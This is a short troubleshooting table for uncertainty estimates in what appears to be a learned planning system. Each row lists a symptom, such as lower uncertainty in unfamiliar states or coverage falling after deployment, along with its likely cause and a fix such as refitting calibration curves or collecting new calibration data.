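| Uncertainty is lower in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones | The encoder maps new situations onto known ones | Compare with a novelty score based on raw observations |
| Ranking is good, but a constant uncertainty gets a better score | Distorted sizes | Fit a curve from stated to actual error |
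| Coverage is right, but the score is no better than a constant's | The estimate doesn't distinguish between states | Replace the estimator; rescaling can't help |
| Coverage falls after a change in β or after deployment | The planner or the environment has left the calibration data | Collect new calibration data with the current settings |
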